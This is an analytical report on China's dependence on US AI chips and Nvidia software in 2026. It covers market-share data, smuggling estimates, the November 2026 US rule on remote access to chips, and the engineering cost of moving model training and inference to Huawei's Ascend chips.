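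The number of chips left over after meeting Chinese demand matters most here. IFP regards large-scale competition abroad as a worst case, in which China imports more Hopper chips than its own companies can use. In October 2026, H200 servers cost Chinese buyers about three times as much as a year earlier, so the country was nowhere near a surplus. A few hundred thousand more chips would probably have gone to domestic customers, but several million would have let Chinese cloud companies choose between expanding at home and abroad.

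## How much of China's AI computing still comes from US chips?

Chips designed by US companies probably provide about half of the AI computing power installed in China at the end of 2026, down from roughly two-thirds a year earlier. The US share is higher if it includes the American chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Such rental was legal until November 2026, when the US government began to require licences for rentals above a certain size. Chinese suppliers now sell more AI chips in China than American suppliers do, but the leading Chinese developers still seem to train their best models mainly on Nvidia hardware.

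### Nvidia's 678,000 chips

According to the market research firm IDC, suppliers shipped about 2.0 million AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026. TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) reports that 678,000 of them came from Nvidia and 572,000 from Huawei. Nvidia's shipments fell 44 percent from a year earlier, which implies a previous total of about 1.2 million, while Huawei's rose from just over 300,000. Among other Chinese designers, Alibaba's T-Head had 7 percent of the market, Cambricon 5 percent, Baidu's Kunlunxin 4 percent and Hygon 3 percent.

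Nvidia's 34% share of China's data-center AI chip market is surprisingly high. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports that H200 exports were still minimal in mid-July and that Jensen Huang had put the company's share of the Chinese market at zero in May. IDC did not specify which Nvidia products it had counted, or whether they included the banned B200 and B300, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Reuters story that revealed the data. AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026), an investment firm's commentary, states that the count excludes the banned chips, but it is further from the original data.

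Smuggled chips could explain part of the total but probably not most of it. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) used 2026 trade statistics to identify at least $11 billion worth of apparent AI servers entering China through other countries. It estimates an average price of roughly $400,000 per server, so $11 billion would buy about 27,500 servers, or 220,000 chips at eight per server. Even if all the chips had arrived by June, they would be only a third of IDC's figure for Nvidia.

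The rest were probably weaker products that the export rules allow, such as the H20 or the RTX Pro graphics cards that Chinese internet companies have ordered by the million. If so, Nvidia's 34 percent is mostly chips much less powerful than the H200.

### Chips, revenue and computing power

A supplier's market share depends heavily on whether the analyst counts chips, revenue or computing power. If a Chinese company buys one Nvidia B300 for every Huawei Ascend 950DT, Nvidia supplies 50 percent of the chips. Epoch AI assumes prices of $40,000 for the B300 and $20,000 for the 950DT, which would give Nvidia 67 percent of the revenue. The B300 is about five times as fast with 8-bit numbers, so Nvidia would supply about 83 percent of the computing power.

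The effect reverses for cheap, cut-down Nvidia chips. The table converts IDC's 678,000 chips into H100-equivalents under three assumptions about which chips they were. Huawei's 572,000 chips provide about 340,000 H100-equivalents if they average 0.59 H100-equivalents each, as Epoch AI's production estimates imply.

| If all of Nvidia's chips were | H100-equivalents per chip | Nvidia's total | Compared with Huawei's total |
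|---|---|---|---|
| H20s | 0.15 | 100,000 | 0.3 times |
| H200s | 1 | 680,000 | 2 times |
| B300s | 2.5 | 1.7 million | 5 times |

A mixture is more likely. If 110,000 of the chips were smuggled B300s (half of the year's apparent smuggling) and the rest were as weak as the H20, Nvidia's total would be about 360,000 H100-equivalents. The two companies would then have supplied China with about the same amount of new computing power.

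### Has Huawei passed Nvidia?

Huawei's Eric Xu said at the end of September 2026 that the company's Ascend chips were now outselling Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). He acknowledged that reliable statistics on Nvidia's sales in China were hard to collect and that he was relying on data Huawei had received.

IDC's count contradicts Xu for the first half of the year, when Nvidia was 106,000 chips ahead. He may still have been right by September. If Huawei makes 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, as Epoch AI estimates, about 930,000 of them should be made in the second half. He may also have left out the graphics cards and smuggled chips.

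The table compares Xu's claim with other estimates. The Chinese shares for 2025 and the first half of 2026 are what remains after subtracting Nvidia's and AMD's shares. The 2026 figure assumes that AMD kept its 2025 share of 4 percent.

| Source | Period | Nvidia's share | Chinese suppliers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrendForce data | 2025 | 55% | 41% |
| Bernstein | 2025 | 40% | No figure |
| IDC | First half of 2026 | 34% | About 62% |
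| Xu | September 2026 | Below Huawei's | No figure |
| Bernstein forecast | 2026 | 8% | No figure |
| TrendForce forecast | 2026 | No figure | 90% |

*China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) also reported in July that Chinese chips had passed half of the market, which fits IDC's count.

The forecast that Chinese suppliers will have 90 percent of the market in 2026 does not fit Nvidia's shipments so far. According to Tom's Hardware, suppliers shipped 4 million accelerators in China in 2025, 2.2 million of them from Nvidia. IDC expects total shipments to grow by 19 percent in 2026, according to AdValorem, which would bring them to about 4.8 million. A 90 percent Chinese share would leave about 480,000 for foreign companies over the whole year, but Nvidia alone had shipped 678,000 by June.

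The forecast could be right only if TrendForce leaves out many of the products that IDC includes. Analysts disagree even about 2025. Bernstein, an investment bank, put Nvidia's market share that year at 40 percent and TrendForce put it at 55 percent, so they must be measuring different things or using different data. TrendForce's own forecast for AI servers gives Chinese chips only 79 percent in 2026.

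These numbers are useful for showing a trend, since Nvidia's share falls quickly in every series. They are much less useful for measuring dependence, because a country can buy most of its new chips from domestic makers and still do most of its hardest work on foreign ones.

### Smuggled chips

Nobody knows how many restricted chips have entered China illegally. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and investigative reporting already document nearly 300,000, which is close to the low end of that range. The true number is probably higher because much smuggling goes undetected, but how much higher is largely a matter of judgement.

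Trade statistics provide a separate check. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The $3.2 billion difference would pay for about 64,000 chips at $50,000 each, including each chip's share of the server. These figures cover only trade with Malaysia, so the total across all countries could be much larger.

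Nanos and colleagues at SemiAnalysis estimate a much larger total, with restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts having ended up in China. A Blackwell in a 72-chip rack draws about 2 kilowatts, and an H200 in an eight-chip server draws up to 1.3 kilowatts. At those rates, 1.5 gigawatts would power about 750,000 Blackwells or 1.2 million H200s, equivalent to between 1.2 million and 1.9 million H100s.

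The two estimates are closer than they look, because SemiAnalysis was writing in December 2026 and Epoch AI's estimate stops a year earlier. The 220,000 chips implied by the 2026 trade data would be about 550,000 H100-equivalents if they were B300s. Adding those to Epoch AI's median gives 1.2 million H100-equivalents, the bottom of the range implied by 1.5 gigawatts.

Mismatched trade records don't prove smuggling. Nanos and colleagues explain that China records where a product was made, while the exporting country records where it sent the product. The same customs category also covers ordinary servers, which are legal to sell. Their best evidence of smuggling is the price, because an ordinary server costs far less than $400,000.

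### The Megaspeed investigation

The largest known case concerns Megaspeed, the Singapore company whose former head, Alice Huang, was central to the reports that led to Jensen Huang's temporary departure. Press estimates of its Nvidia purchases range from more than $7 billion (a headline in The Information) to $12 billion (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). At $50,000 per chip, that is 140,000 to 240,000 chips.

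Not all of Megaspeed's chips necessarily went to China. The company also rented computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, which was legal at the time. Moving the chips to China without a licence broke US export rules, so investigators have to establish where the servers physically went.

The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press story. In June 2025, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. US agents also inspected the company alongside Singaporean police and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. Singapore's government has confirmed that it investigated possible false declarations about servers sent to Malaysia.

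In November 2026, more than two years after it began, the case was still at the investigation stage. The two departments promised to punish "any criminal conduct that may have occurred". EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reported that their statement did not accuse Nvidia or Commerce officials of wrongdoing, and that House Democrats had asked Lutnick whether someone had halted the inquiry.

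Diplomacy may have slowed enforcement. Bessent said the Commerce Department was late to restrict exports to Megaspeed, and Trump suggested that Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China. If so, the amount of smuggling depends partly on how much the US government wants to stop it at the time, and partly on the smugglers' skill.

### The chips inside China

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips. Their share has fallen over time and is smaller than that of any of the largest American cloud companies.

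Epoch AI's smuggling study finds that the 300,000 documented H100-equivalents smuggled into China equal about a quarter of what China had bought legally or made for itself. Legal purchases and domestic production therefore totaled about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Huawei had made about 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs by then, which supply about 580,000 H100-equivalents if a 910B is half as fast as a 910C. By this rough estimate, most of the remaining 620,000 would be American chips that Chinese companies bought legally, such as the A800, H800 and H20.

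The table extends this to the end of 2026, in millions of H100-equivalents. It adds China's estimated production for the year, about 100,000 licensed H200s, a similar amount of computing power from weaker Nvidia chips, and an estimate of smuggled chips based on the trade data.

| Chips located in China | End of 2025 | Added in 2026 | End of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-designed | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
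| American, bought legally | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| American, smuggled | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| American share of the total | 68% | 39% | 54% |

The number of smuggled chips is the largest source of error. Across Epoch AI's range for that number, the American share at the end of 2025 could be from 61 to 79 percent. If no chips had been smuggled in during 2026, the American share at the end of that year would be about 47 percent. The table also leaves out the smaller Chinese designers' output before 2026 and doesn't subtract chips that have failed or been retired. Both corrections would lower the American share somewhat, the second because the oldest chips are mostly American.

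Even with these uncertainties, China's position changed a great deal in one year. Most of the computing power China added in 2026 came from Chinese-designed chips, and the largest American contribution was probably illegal. Licensed sales, which the dependence claim is about, supplied around a tenth of the new computing power. But many of the Chinese-designed chips contain Korean memory or TSMC dies, so they still rely on foreign technology.

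### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can use Nvidia chips without owning them or bringing them into China. It can send its data to a computer in Malaysia, train a model there and download the result. This was legal for years because US export controls applied to goods, software and technology that crossed a border, but not to computing time. The Bureau of Industry and Security said so in a 2009 advisory opinion and confirmed it in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Wiley.

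Estimates of how much computing power China rents overseas are indirect. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates a total of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range from 1.8 million to 4.8 million, by adding up legal imports, smuggled chips, domestic chips and overseas cloud services. It finds that most of this comes from domestic chips and overseas rental. The stock inside China was about 1.9 million at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's figures. The difference suggests that Chinese companies were renting roughly 900,000 H100-equivalents, though subtracting one study's total from another's is crude.

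*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a post from May 2026, estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 were available to rent. That is ten times the 900,000 that Chinese companies may have rented. If they did rent that many, American chips supplied nearly 80 percent of all the computing power Chinese companies used at the end of 2025, compared with 68 percent of the computing power inside China.

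Estimating the total from demand gives a much less certain answer. ChinaTalk's demand-side version of *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates how much computing China's AI services and training runs require, then divides it by the share of the country's chips that are working at any moment. Its central assumption of 20 percent implies a total of roughly 3.7 million H100-equivalents, and changing that share by one percentage point moves the total by about 186,000. With the same demand, the total would be about 7.4 million if the share were 10 percent and about 2.5 million if it were 30 percent.

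The US government became more concerned about chip rental in July 2026, when the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model that scored nearly as high on benchmarks as the latest American systems. In August, the bureau's enforcement staff began listing countries with Nvidia chips that Chinese companies used remotely, and countries with smuggling markets, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commerce Department had earlier shelved a draft rule that would have curbed chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand.

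Renting chips to Chinese companies gives the US more leverage than selling them. A company that rents out chips can end a Chinese customer's access in a day, which nobody can do with an exported H200, and the US can put pressure on that company through its future chip supplies. If the US wants to keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology, it therefore has good reason to favour rental over exports. The administration instead approved H200 exports first and then restricted rental.

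### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's new rule is *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). According to the bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which is unusual for an export rule. It came within days of Bessent's public criticism of the Commerce Department over Megaspeed.

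The rule controls the chips rather than the rental contract. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers an advanced AI chip needs a licence if they know it is going to a data centre, in any country, that will provide "a significant volume of computing power" to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The requirement also applies if a data centre buys its chips for other customers and later starts serving Chinese ones.

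This approach partly avoids a legal problem. Stanciuc noted in August that Congress had given the bureau powers over the movement of goods, and that it was unclear whether these covered cloud services. The House has passed a bill to grant that authority explicitly, but the Senate has not. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls some of the bureau's statements about the legality of earlier rentals contestable, so companies may challenge them.

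"Significant" means a total of more than 12 million TPP at one data centre or across several that operate as a single system. An H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H200s, or 95 servers. For other chips, the limit is 220 B300s or 85 Rubin chips, slightly more than one Rubin rack. These amounts are far too small to train a leading model but enough to run a modest service. By IAPS's estimate for DeepSeek, 760 H200s could in theory serve about 6 million users a month.

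The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that an online service shows its users. ByteDance, Alibaba and other internet companies can therefore keep renting chips abroad for much of their ordinary business. Officials will judge licence applications case by case. This is more lenient than the policy for Chinese companies that want to own chips in a third country, because the Bureau of Industry and Security still presumes it will refuse those applications.

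A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. The bureau considers the risk of diversion from these countries unacceptable. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without this licence, while a Malaysian competitor cannot. Neither company can rent more than the threshold amount to a Chinese developer without permission.

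The rule also makes it harder for chip designers in restricted countries to have advanced chips made abroad. It formally cancels the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the US never enforced.

The Associated Press reported on 16 November that the rule "took effect immediately", but the rule's text sets the effective date as the day of publication, 19 November.

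| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 16 November 2026 | The bureau files the rule for public inspection |
| 19 November 2026 | The rule is published and takes effect |
| 21 December 2026 | Last day for qualifying shipments that were already on their way |
| 17 February 2027 | Deadline for data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold to obtain a licence |

The December and February dates come from AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), which summarises SemiAnalysis's work. They match the 30-day and 90-day periods that Morrison Foerster describes. A data centre that keeps serving Chinese customers without a licence after the deadline will "face future export restrictions".

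The new restrictions cover data centres anywhere that serve companies from countries under arms embargoes. They are aimed at cases such as a data centre in Thailand with a Chinese tenant. Data centres already providing such services have 90 days to get licences. Some accounts also misdescribe who is affected. Johnson wrote that the restrictions covered data centres in the embargoed countries, and that the 90 days applied to companies with pending chip sales.

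Businesses reacted before the deadlines. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, that data centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and that banks had paused related loans. AIAIAI.FYI reports that, by SemiAnalysis's count, customers or suppliers had delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion in AI cloud business since the rule.

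Chinese companies may still be able to use American chips remotely by renting less than the threshold amount from each of several unconnected data centres, which would suit inference better than training. Nanos and colleagues also point out that Chinese companies may legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. The new requirement applies to exports and to transfers within foreign countries, so it seems not to cover data centres in the United States. On 12 November a group of senators had asked the Commerce Department to deal with the American subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

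### Which chips trained China's leading models

A developer might run most of its daily work on Ascend chips and still need Nvidia chips to train its next model. The chips in a large training run have to work together for weeks, and a fault in one can interrupt the others.

The evidence suggests that this is what happened in 2026, though little of it is direct. In July, when Chinese chips had passed half the market, Li reported that Nvidia still dominated the training of the most advanced models. The Chinese government's reported plan to reserve imported H200s for training is also good evidence. Officials wanted to reduce the use of American chips, so they would have had no reason to make an exception for training if Ascend chips had worked equally well.

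The evidence about individual models is weaker. After Moonshot released Kimi K3, a senior White House official accused the company of illegally obtaining Nvidia's best hardware and of using such chips remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand. If Moonshot did use restricted chips remotely, that was probably legal at the time. But the official made the accusations in a social media post without coordinating with the Commerce Department, and an American official has an interest in attributing a Chinese success to American chips.

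DeepSeek had its early success with Nvidia's H800, but it has since worked with Huawei's Ascend chips for more than a year and released software to make them easier to use, according to ServerNews. This shows that a leading developer takes Ascend chips seriously. It doesn't show that DeepSeek trained its best model on them, since running a finished model on a new chip is a much smaller task than training one.

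Chinese developers also have reasons not to say which chips they use. Admitting to using smuggled chips would risk US sanctions, and praising Nvidia's chips would annoy the Chinese government, which wants them to buy Chinese ones. Claims to have trained a model entirely on Chinese hardware also deserve caution, because they please the government and help Huawei's sales.

The November rule will probably sharpen the division between training and inference. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to move training back to China and run inference abroad, according to AIAIAI.FYI. They would have to train on the American chips already in the country or on Huawei's Ascend chips, and Huawei says it cannot meet Chinese demand. That would make the 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong more valuable to Chinese developers and give the Chinese government a stronger reason to let them in.

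## How tied are Chinese developers to Nvidia's software?

Chinese developers can leave Nvidia's software, but switching takes engineering time and they lose some of their chips' speed. By the end of 2025, China Telecom had trained a model with more than a trillion parameters (weights) on Huawei's Ascend chips. Dependence on Nvidia's software is greatest for training and among companies without specialists in low-level chip programming. It is falling as DeepSeek and Huawei publish tools for Ascend chips and as AI systems get better at writing chip code.

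### From a model's code to the chip

Most developers describe a model in PyTorch, a free framework that lets them write "multiply these two matrices" without specifying how a particular chip should do it. For each operation, PyTorch calls a kernel, a small program written for one kind of chip. Other software combines operations, moves data between chips and serves the finished model to users. According to Epoch AI, changing only the inference software, which runs the finished model, can change the same hardware's speed more than tenfold.

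CUDA is Nvidia's set of tools and libraries for these lower layers, and CANN is Huawei's. The table follows the description in Zheng Yu (2026), *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference*, a study of moving AI work to Ascend chips.

| Layer | What it does | On Nvidia chips | On Ascend chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Lets developers describe a model | PyTorch | PyTorch with an add-on, torch_npu |
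| Serving software | Runs a finished model for many users | vLLM | vLLM with a plugin, vLLM-Ascend |
| Compiler | Combines operations or records them for fast replay | TorchInductor, CUDA Graph | ACL Graph |
| Kernel libraries | Supply tuned routines for common operations | cuBLAS, cuDNN | CANN's operator library |
| Communication | Moves data between chips | NCCL | HCCL |
| Runtime and driver | Start kernels and manage memory | CUDA runtime, Nvidia driver | CANN runtime, Ascend driver |

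A developer who uses only common operations may never notice the lower layers. Problems arise when a model needs a kernel that exists only for Nvidia chips, because Huawei's chips work differently inside. *ENEC* (2026), a paper on compressing models for Ascend, describes an Ascend core as having one unit for multiplying matrices and two for simpler operations on long rows of numbers. Those two units can only work on data in a small local buffer, typically of 192 kilobytes, so a programmer using AscendC, Huawei's language for writing kernels, has to plan how to cut the data into pieces and when to move each one. Adapting a kernel tuned for Nvidia's chips means redoing that plan as well as rewriting the code in another language.

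### Moving one model from CUDA to CANN

*Intern Lumina U2* (Yu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes moving a model that understands and generates images to Huawei's Ascend chips. Most of the model's PyTorch code carried over unchanged. Importing one Huawei module at the start redirected every call for an Nvidia chip to an Ascend chip, so the team did not have to rewrite the lines that mentioned CUDA.

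The model's experts needed much more work. Each layer that contains experts has 256 of them and sends each fragment of text or image to eight. On Nvidia chips, one kernel handles the whole operation. The team rebuilt it from smaller CANN routines that sort the fragments by expert, multiply each group by that expert's weights and put the results back in order.

CANN's routine for multiplying the groups worked only in the forward direction, which is all that inference needs. Training also needs a backward pass, which calculates gradients: how much the model's error would change if each number changed slightly. If the forward step multiplies inputs X by weights W to produce Y, the backward pass needs two more multiplications:

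gradient of X = gradient of Y × Wᵀ

gradient of W = Xᵀ × gradient of Y

(The raised T means that the rows and columns swap places.) The team had to write this backward pass itself.

Attention, the operation that relates each fragment to the others, caused a subtler problem. A table of true and false values, called a mask, controls which fragments the model may use. In PyTorch's usual convention, "true" means that the model may use a fragment, but in Huawei's routine it means that the fragment is hidden. A programmer who missed this difference would get no error message, but the model would learn from the wrong fragments. Another version of the routine ignored the mask, also without warning.

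Ascend was more convenient in one respect, because CANN could run the trained experts in the format training had stored them in, while the team's Nvidia version first had to split them up and make a second copy.

Huawei employees co-wrote the paper, so the team had better access to expert help than most companies would. Blablová and Rahman report that Huawei has sent engineers to large customers such as Baidu, Tencent and iFlytek to help move their code and keep it running.

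### Why leaving is expensive

CUDA is eleven or twelve years older than CANN. Over that time, programmers have written a huge amount of code for it, found many of its bugs and published answers to common problems. In 2025, Blablová and Rahman found that developers often described CANN as unstable and poorly documented.

In a July 2026 study, Zheng Yu set up two inference services on a machine with 16 Ascend 910s, both using models based on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. One graded other AI models' answers, and the other answered questions about images. Huawei's plugin already included code for the DeepSeek model, but he still had to make 12 changes to the plugin before both services worked correctly.

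Most of the bugs came from combinations of features. The plugin's developers had tested the model with text and without dividing its layers between groups of chips. Zheng Yu's image model was so large that he had to divide it, and nobody had tested that arrangement. One bug corrupted the data passing between groups of chips, and the service kept running but gave wrong answers. He also had to turn off several features that would have made the services faster.

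Both services eventually worked, and the image model scored at least as well as the reference version. But faults inside Huawei's kernels kept crashing the software under heavy use, and the cause was hard to identify from the error codes. Zheng Yu had to run a separate program that checked the service every 30 seconds and restarted it when it failed. The grading service worked best with about four streams of requests at a time. With six, each stream ran about five times slower.

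He concluded that engineering effort, not the price of the chips, made up most of the total cost. This was one team's experience with one machine, and he had deliberately chosen difficult models. He also did not run the same services on Nvidia chips, so the study describes what the move involved but doesn't measure the extra cost.

Some of the work recurs. A new version of the plugin can break earlier repairs. Each new family of models also brings new kinds of attention and new ways of choosing experts, which need new kernels to run on Ascend. *CANN Bench* (Gao, Pan and Su, 2026), a paper from Huawei, acknowledges that programmers can't write kernels by hand fast enough to keep up.

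### Why training is harder to move

Inference is easier to move because the model is already finished. An engineer can run it on both kinds of chip and compare its answers to the same questions. If a server crashes, its users lose a few requests while it restarts, but the other servers keep running. A company can also move one service at a time and keep the rest on Nvidia chips.

Training requires extra kernels for the backward pass, and a single fault can interrupt the whole run. Mistakes are also harder to find. *ForgeTrain* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that adding numbers in the wrong order or losing a little precision may have no visible effect in a single training step, but the error can build up over a long run. By the time the model is noticeably worse, the company may have wasted weeks of computing.

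The Chinese companies ByteDance and Tencent planned to use Huawei's chips for inference and keep their Nvidia chips for training, according to Blablová and Rahman.

### How much speed is lost

Engineers measure training efficiency by model FLOPs utilisation, the share of a chip's theoretical speed that goes into useful calculation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula:

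utilisation = (fragments of text processed per second × operations per fragment) ÷ peak operations per second

The guide recommends aiming for utilisation above 40 percent and investigating anything below 30 percent. Utilisation usually falls as models and clusters grow, because chips spend more time exchanging data and waiting. It also tends to be lower for sparse models, which use only some of their experts for each fragment.

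The table combines measurements from *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), He and colleagues and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

| Chips | Model | Software | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 6,000 Ascends | Pangu Ultra MoE (sparse) | Huawei's own | 30% |
| Ascend 910Cs | DeepSeek-V4-Pro (sparse, 1.6 trillion parameters) | Published open-source recipe | 12% |
| Ascend 910Cs | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | The same recipe after optimisation | 34% |
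| 2 Ascend 910s | MiniCPM5 (1 billion parameters) | MindSpeed, a standard framework for Ascend | 40% |
| 2 Nvidia H100s | MiniCPM5 (1 billion parameters) | Megatron-LM, a standard framework for Nvidia | 49% |
| 8 Nvidia H100s | MiniCPM5 (sparse, 16 billion parameters) | Megatron-LM | 24% |
| Nvidia B300s | Beam | Developers' optimised version | 21% |

The two tests of the small MiniCPM5 model are the fairest comparison because they ran the same model on both kinds of chip. The Ascends achieved 83 percent of the H100s' utilisation (40.2 divided by 48.5).

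This fits the earlier figures for the 910C, which has 76 percent of the H100's theoretical speed but performed only 60 percent as well in DeepSeek's tests, so its utilisation was about 79 percent of the H100's. In both cases, the weaker chip and the lower utilisation reduced performance by similar amounts. Blablová and Rahman interpreted DeepSeek's figure more generously, as 60 percent of the H100's theoretical speed. The 910C would then have reached about 80 percent of its own peak, better than the 70 to 75 percent that H100s reach in matrix multiplication tests. That seems unlikely given the state of Huawei's software.

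For the largest sparse models, utilisation of 30 to 34 percent on Ascend is respectable, since sparse models can fall below 25 percent even on Nvidia chips. But utilisation is a share of each chip's peak, so a chip with higher utilisation can still do less work. A 910C at 34 percent does about 260 trillion useful operations a second, while a B300 at 21 percent does about 470 trillion.

### Where the time goes on an Ascend cluster

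The measurements of DeepSeek-V4-Pro come from a team at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, which gave the finished model further training on planning and scheduling problems. With the published recipe, the team used less than 12 percent of the chips' theoretical speed. It then tripled this by dividing the model between chips differently, moving some data to ordinary computer memory and rewriting slow kernels. A company using the original recipe would need almost three times as many chips to do the same work in the same time, which is a serious waste because China is short of chips.

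The team found weaknesses in Huawei's software when it analyzed the original version. Communication between chips took 52 percent of total kernel time. Ordinary matrix multiplication ran well, keeping the matrix units busy about 85 to 95 percent of the time. The model's unusual form of attention took about a quarter of the calculation time but left the arithmetic units mostly idle, because the kernels spent so long finding and moving scattered data.

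A single training step also launched more than 200,000 kernels. More than half of them finished in under 20 millionths of a second, and many only copied numbers or changed their format. The team combined many of these small kernels to avoid storing and reloading the data between them. Nvidia's chips have the same problem, but engineers have had more time to develop compilers for them that combine operations automatically.

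### Training runs that failed and succeeded

The best-known failure is DeepSeek's. In July 2025, the company was rumoured to have trained its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried, and Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

Other organisations have succeeded in training models on Chinese chips. Blablová and Rahman identify iFlytek's Spark 3.5, released in January 2024, as the first large language model reportedly trained entirely on Chinese hardware. TeleChat3-MoE, which China Telecom and Huawei describe in the *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (2025), is the largest model in the table below that was trained entirely on Chinese chips.

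| Model | Organisation | Date of release or report | Parameters | Training on Chinese chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spark 3.5 | iFlytek | January 2024 | No figure | All of it, reportedly |
| Pangu Ultra MoE | Huawei | May 2025 | 718 billion | All of it, on about 6,000 chips |
| TeleChat3-MoE | China Telecom | December 2025 | 105 billion to over 1 trillion | All of it, on clusters of thousands of chips |
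| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, specialised version | Shenzhen Loop Area Institute | July 2026 | 1.6 trillion | Further training of an existing model |
| Intern Lumina U2 | Shanghai AI Laboratory | October 2026 | 17 billion | Further training of an existing model, on 1,024 chips |

The specialised DeepSeek model and Intern Lumina U2 are weaker evidence of independence because both teams started with a model someone else had trained. Training from scratch takes much longer and gives errors more time to accumulate. China Telecom's engineers developed ways to check individual operations and whole training runs against results from other hardware, which suggests they did not assume the Ascend version was accurate.

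Developers rarely publish the cost of these runs, but chip prices give a rough idea. The Ascend 910B sold for about 120,000 yuan ($16,000), according to Blablová and Rahman. At that price, the 1,024 chips used for Intern Lumina U2 were worth about $16 million, and 6,000 chips would be worth about $96 million. These figures exclude servers and networking, and the owners can reuse the chips for other models.

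The successes show that Ascend software can train very large models, especially with Huawei's help, but not that it works at the scale of the biggest American runs. In 2025, Blablová and Rahman noted that Huawei's disclosed training runs used several thousand chips, compared with hundreds of thousands at the frontier. Huawei now claims 35 percent utilisation on a cluster of 100,000 chips, but it has an obvious interest in reporting a good result.

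### Open code and shared languages

Huawei announced in August 2025 that it would open CANN's source code. This should help with problems like Zheng Yu's. He could repair the serving plugin because he could change its code, but he couldn't trace the faults inside Huawei's compiled kernels.

DeepSeek has made a larger practical contribution. On 30 September 2026, it released Ascend versions of several of its own tools, according to *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026). They include DeepGEMM for matrix multiplication, FlashMLA for attention and DeepEP for sending data between experts. *DeepSeek and Huawei release open-source Ascend AI programming tools* (Uko, 2026) reported that the tools build on CANN, so they strengthen Huawei's platform and spare other companies from writing the same kernels.

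The release also added Ascend support to TileLang, a language for writing kernels. The programmer describes how to divide data into blocks and what to do with each block, and a compiler produces code for a particular chip. Developers who write kernels in TileLang have less to rewrite when they change chips.

Shared languages don't guarantee speed, though. The Shenzhen team found that kernels written in Triton, an older language of this type, gave correct results on Ascend but made poor use of the chips' local buffers. The team rewrote them in AscendC.

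Analysts disagree about how far CANN has come. Epoch AI thought in September 2026 that it was still years behind CUDA. A month later, Shan and Patel of SemiAnalysis called Huawei's software ecosystem "already mature and well developed". They expected DeepSeek to use mainly Huawei's software and chips by 2028, or even 2027. Each description could be fair for some users. DeepSeek has engineers who can write fast kernels for a new chip, while a hospital or a small software company needs software that works as soon as they install it.

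Huawei wants Ascend to suit those customers too. It aims for the chips to run every AI model, according to The Irish Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's answer to Nvidia AI chips* (2026). Supporting a model at release would remove one reason to wait for Nvidia chips, but Zheng Yu's experience shows that official support may cover only the simplest way of running it.

### AI systems that write chip code

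AI systems could ease the switch away from Nvidia's software more than any single library could, because they can write new kernels as models change. But *MultiKernelBench* (2025) tested seven language models on 285 kernel-writing tasks and found that their performance varied widely between types of chip. *AscendCraft* (January 2026) reported that models writing AscendC directly rarely produced correct kernels, because there were few public examples and little documentation to learn from. CUDA's long history therefore initially gave Nvidia an advantage with AI programmers as well as human ones.

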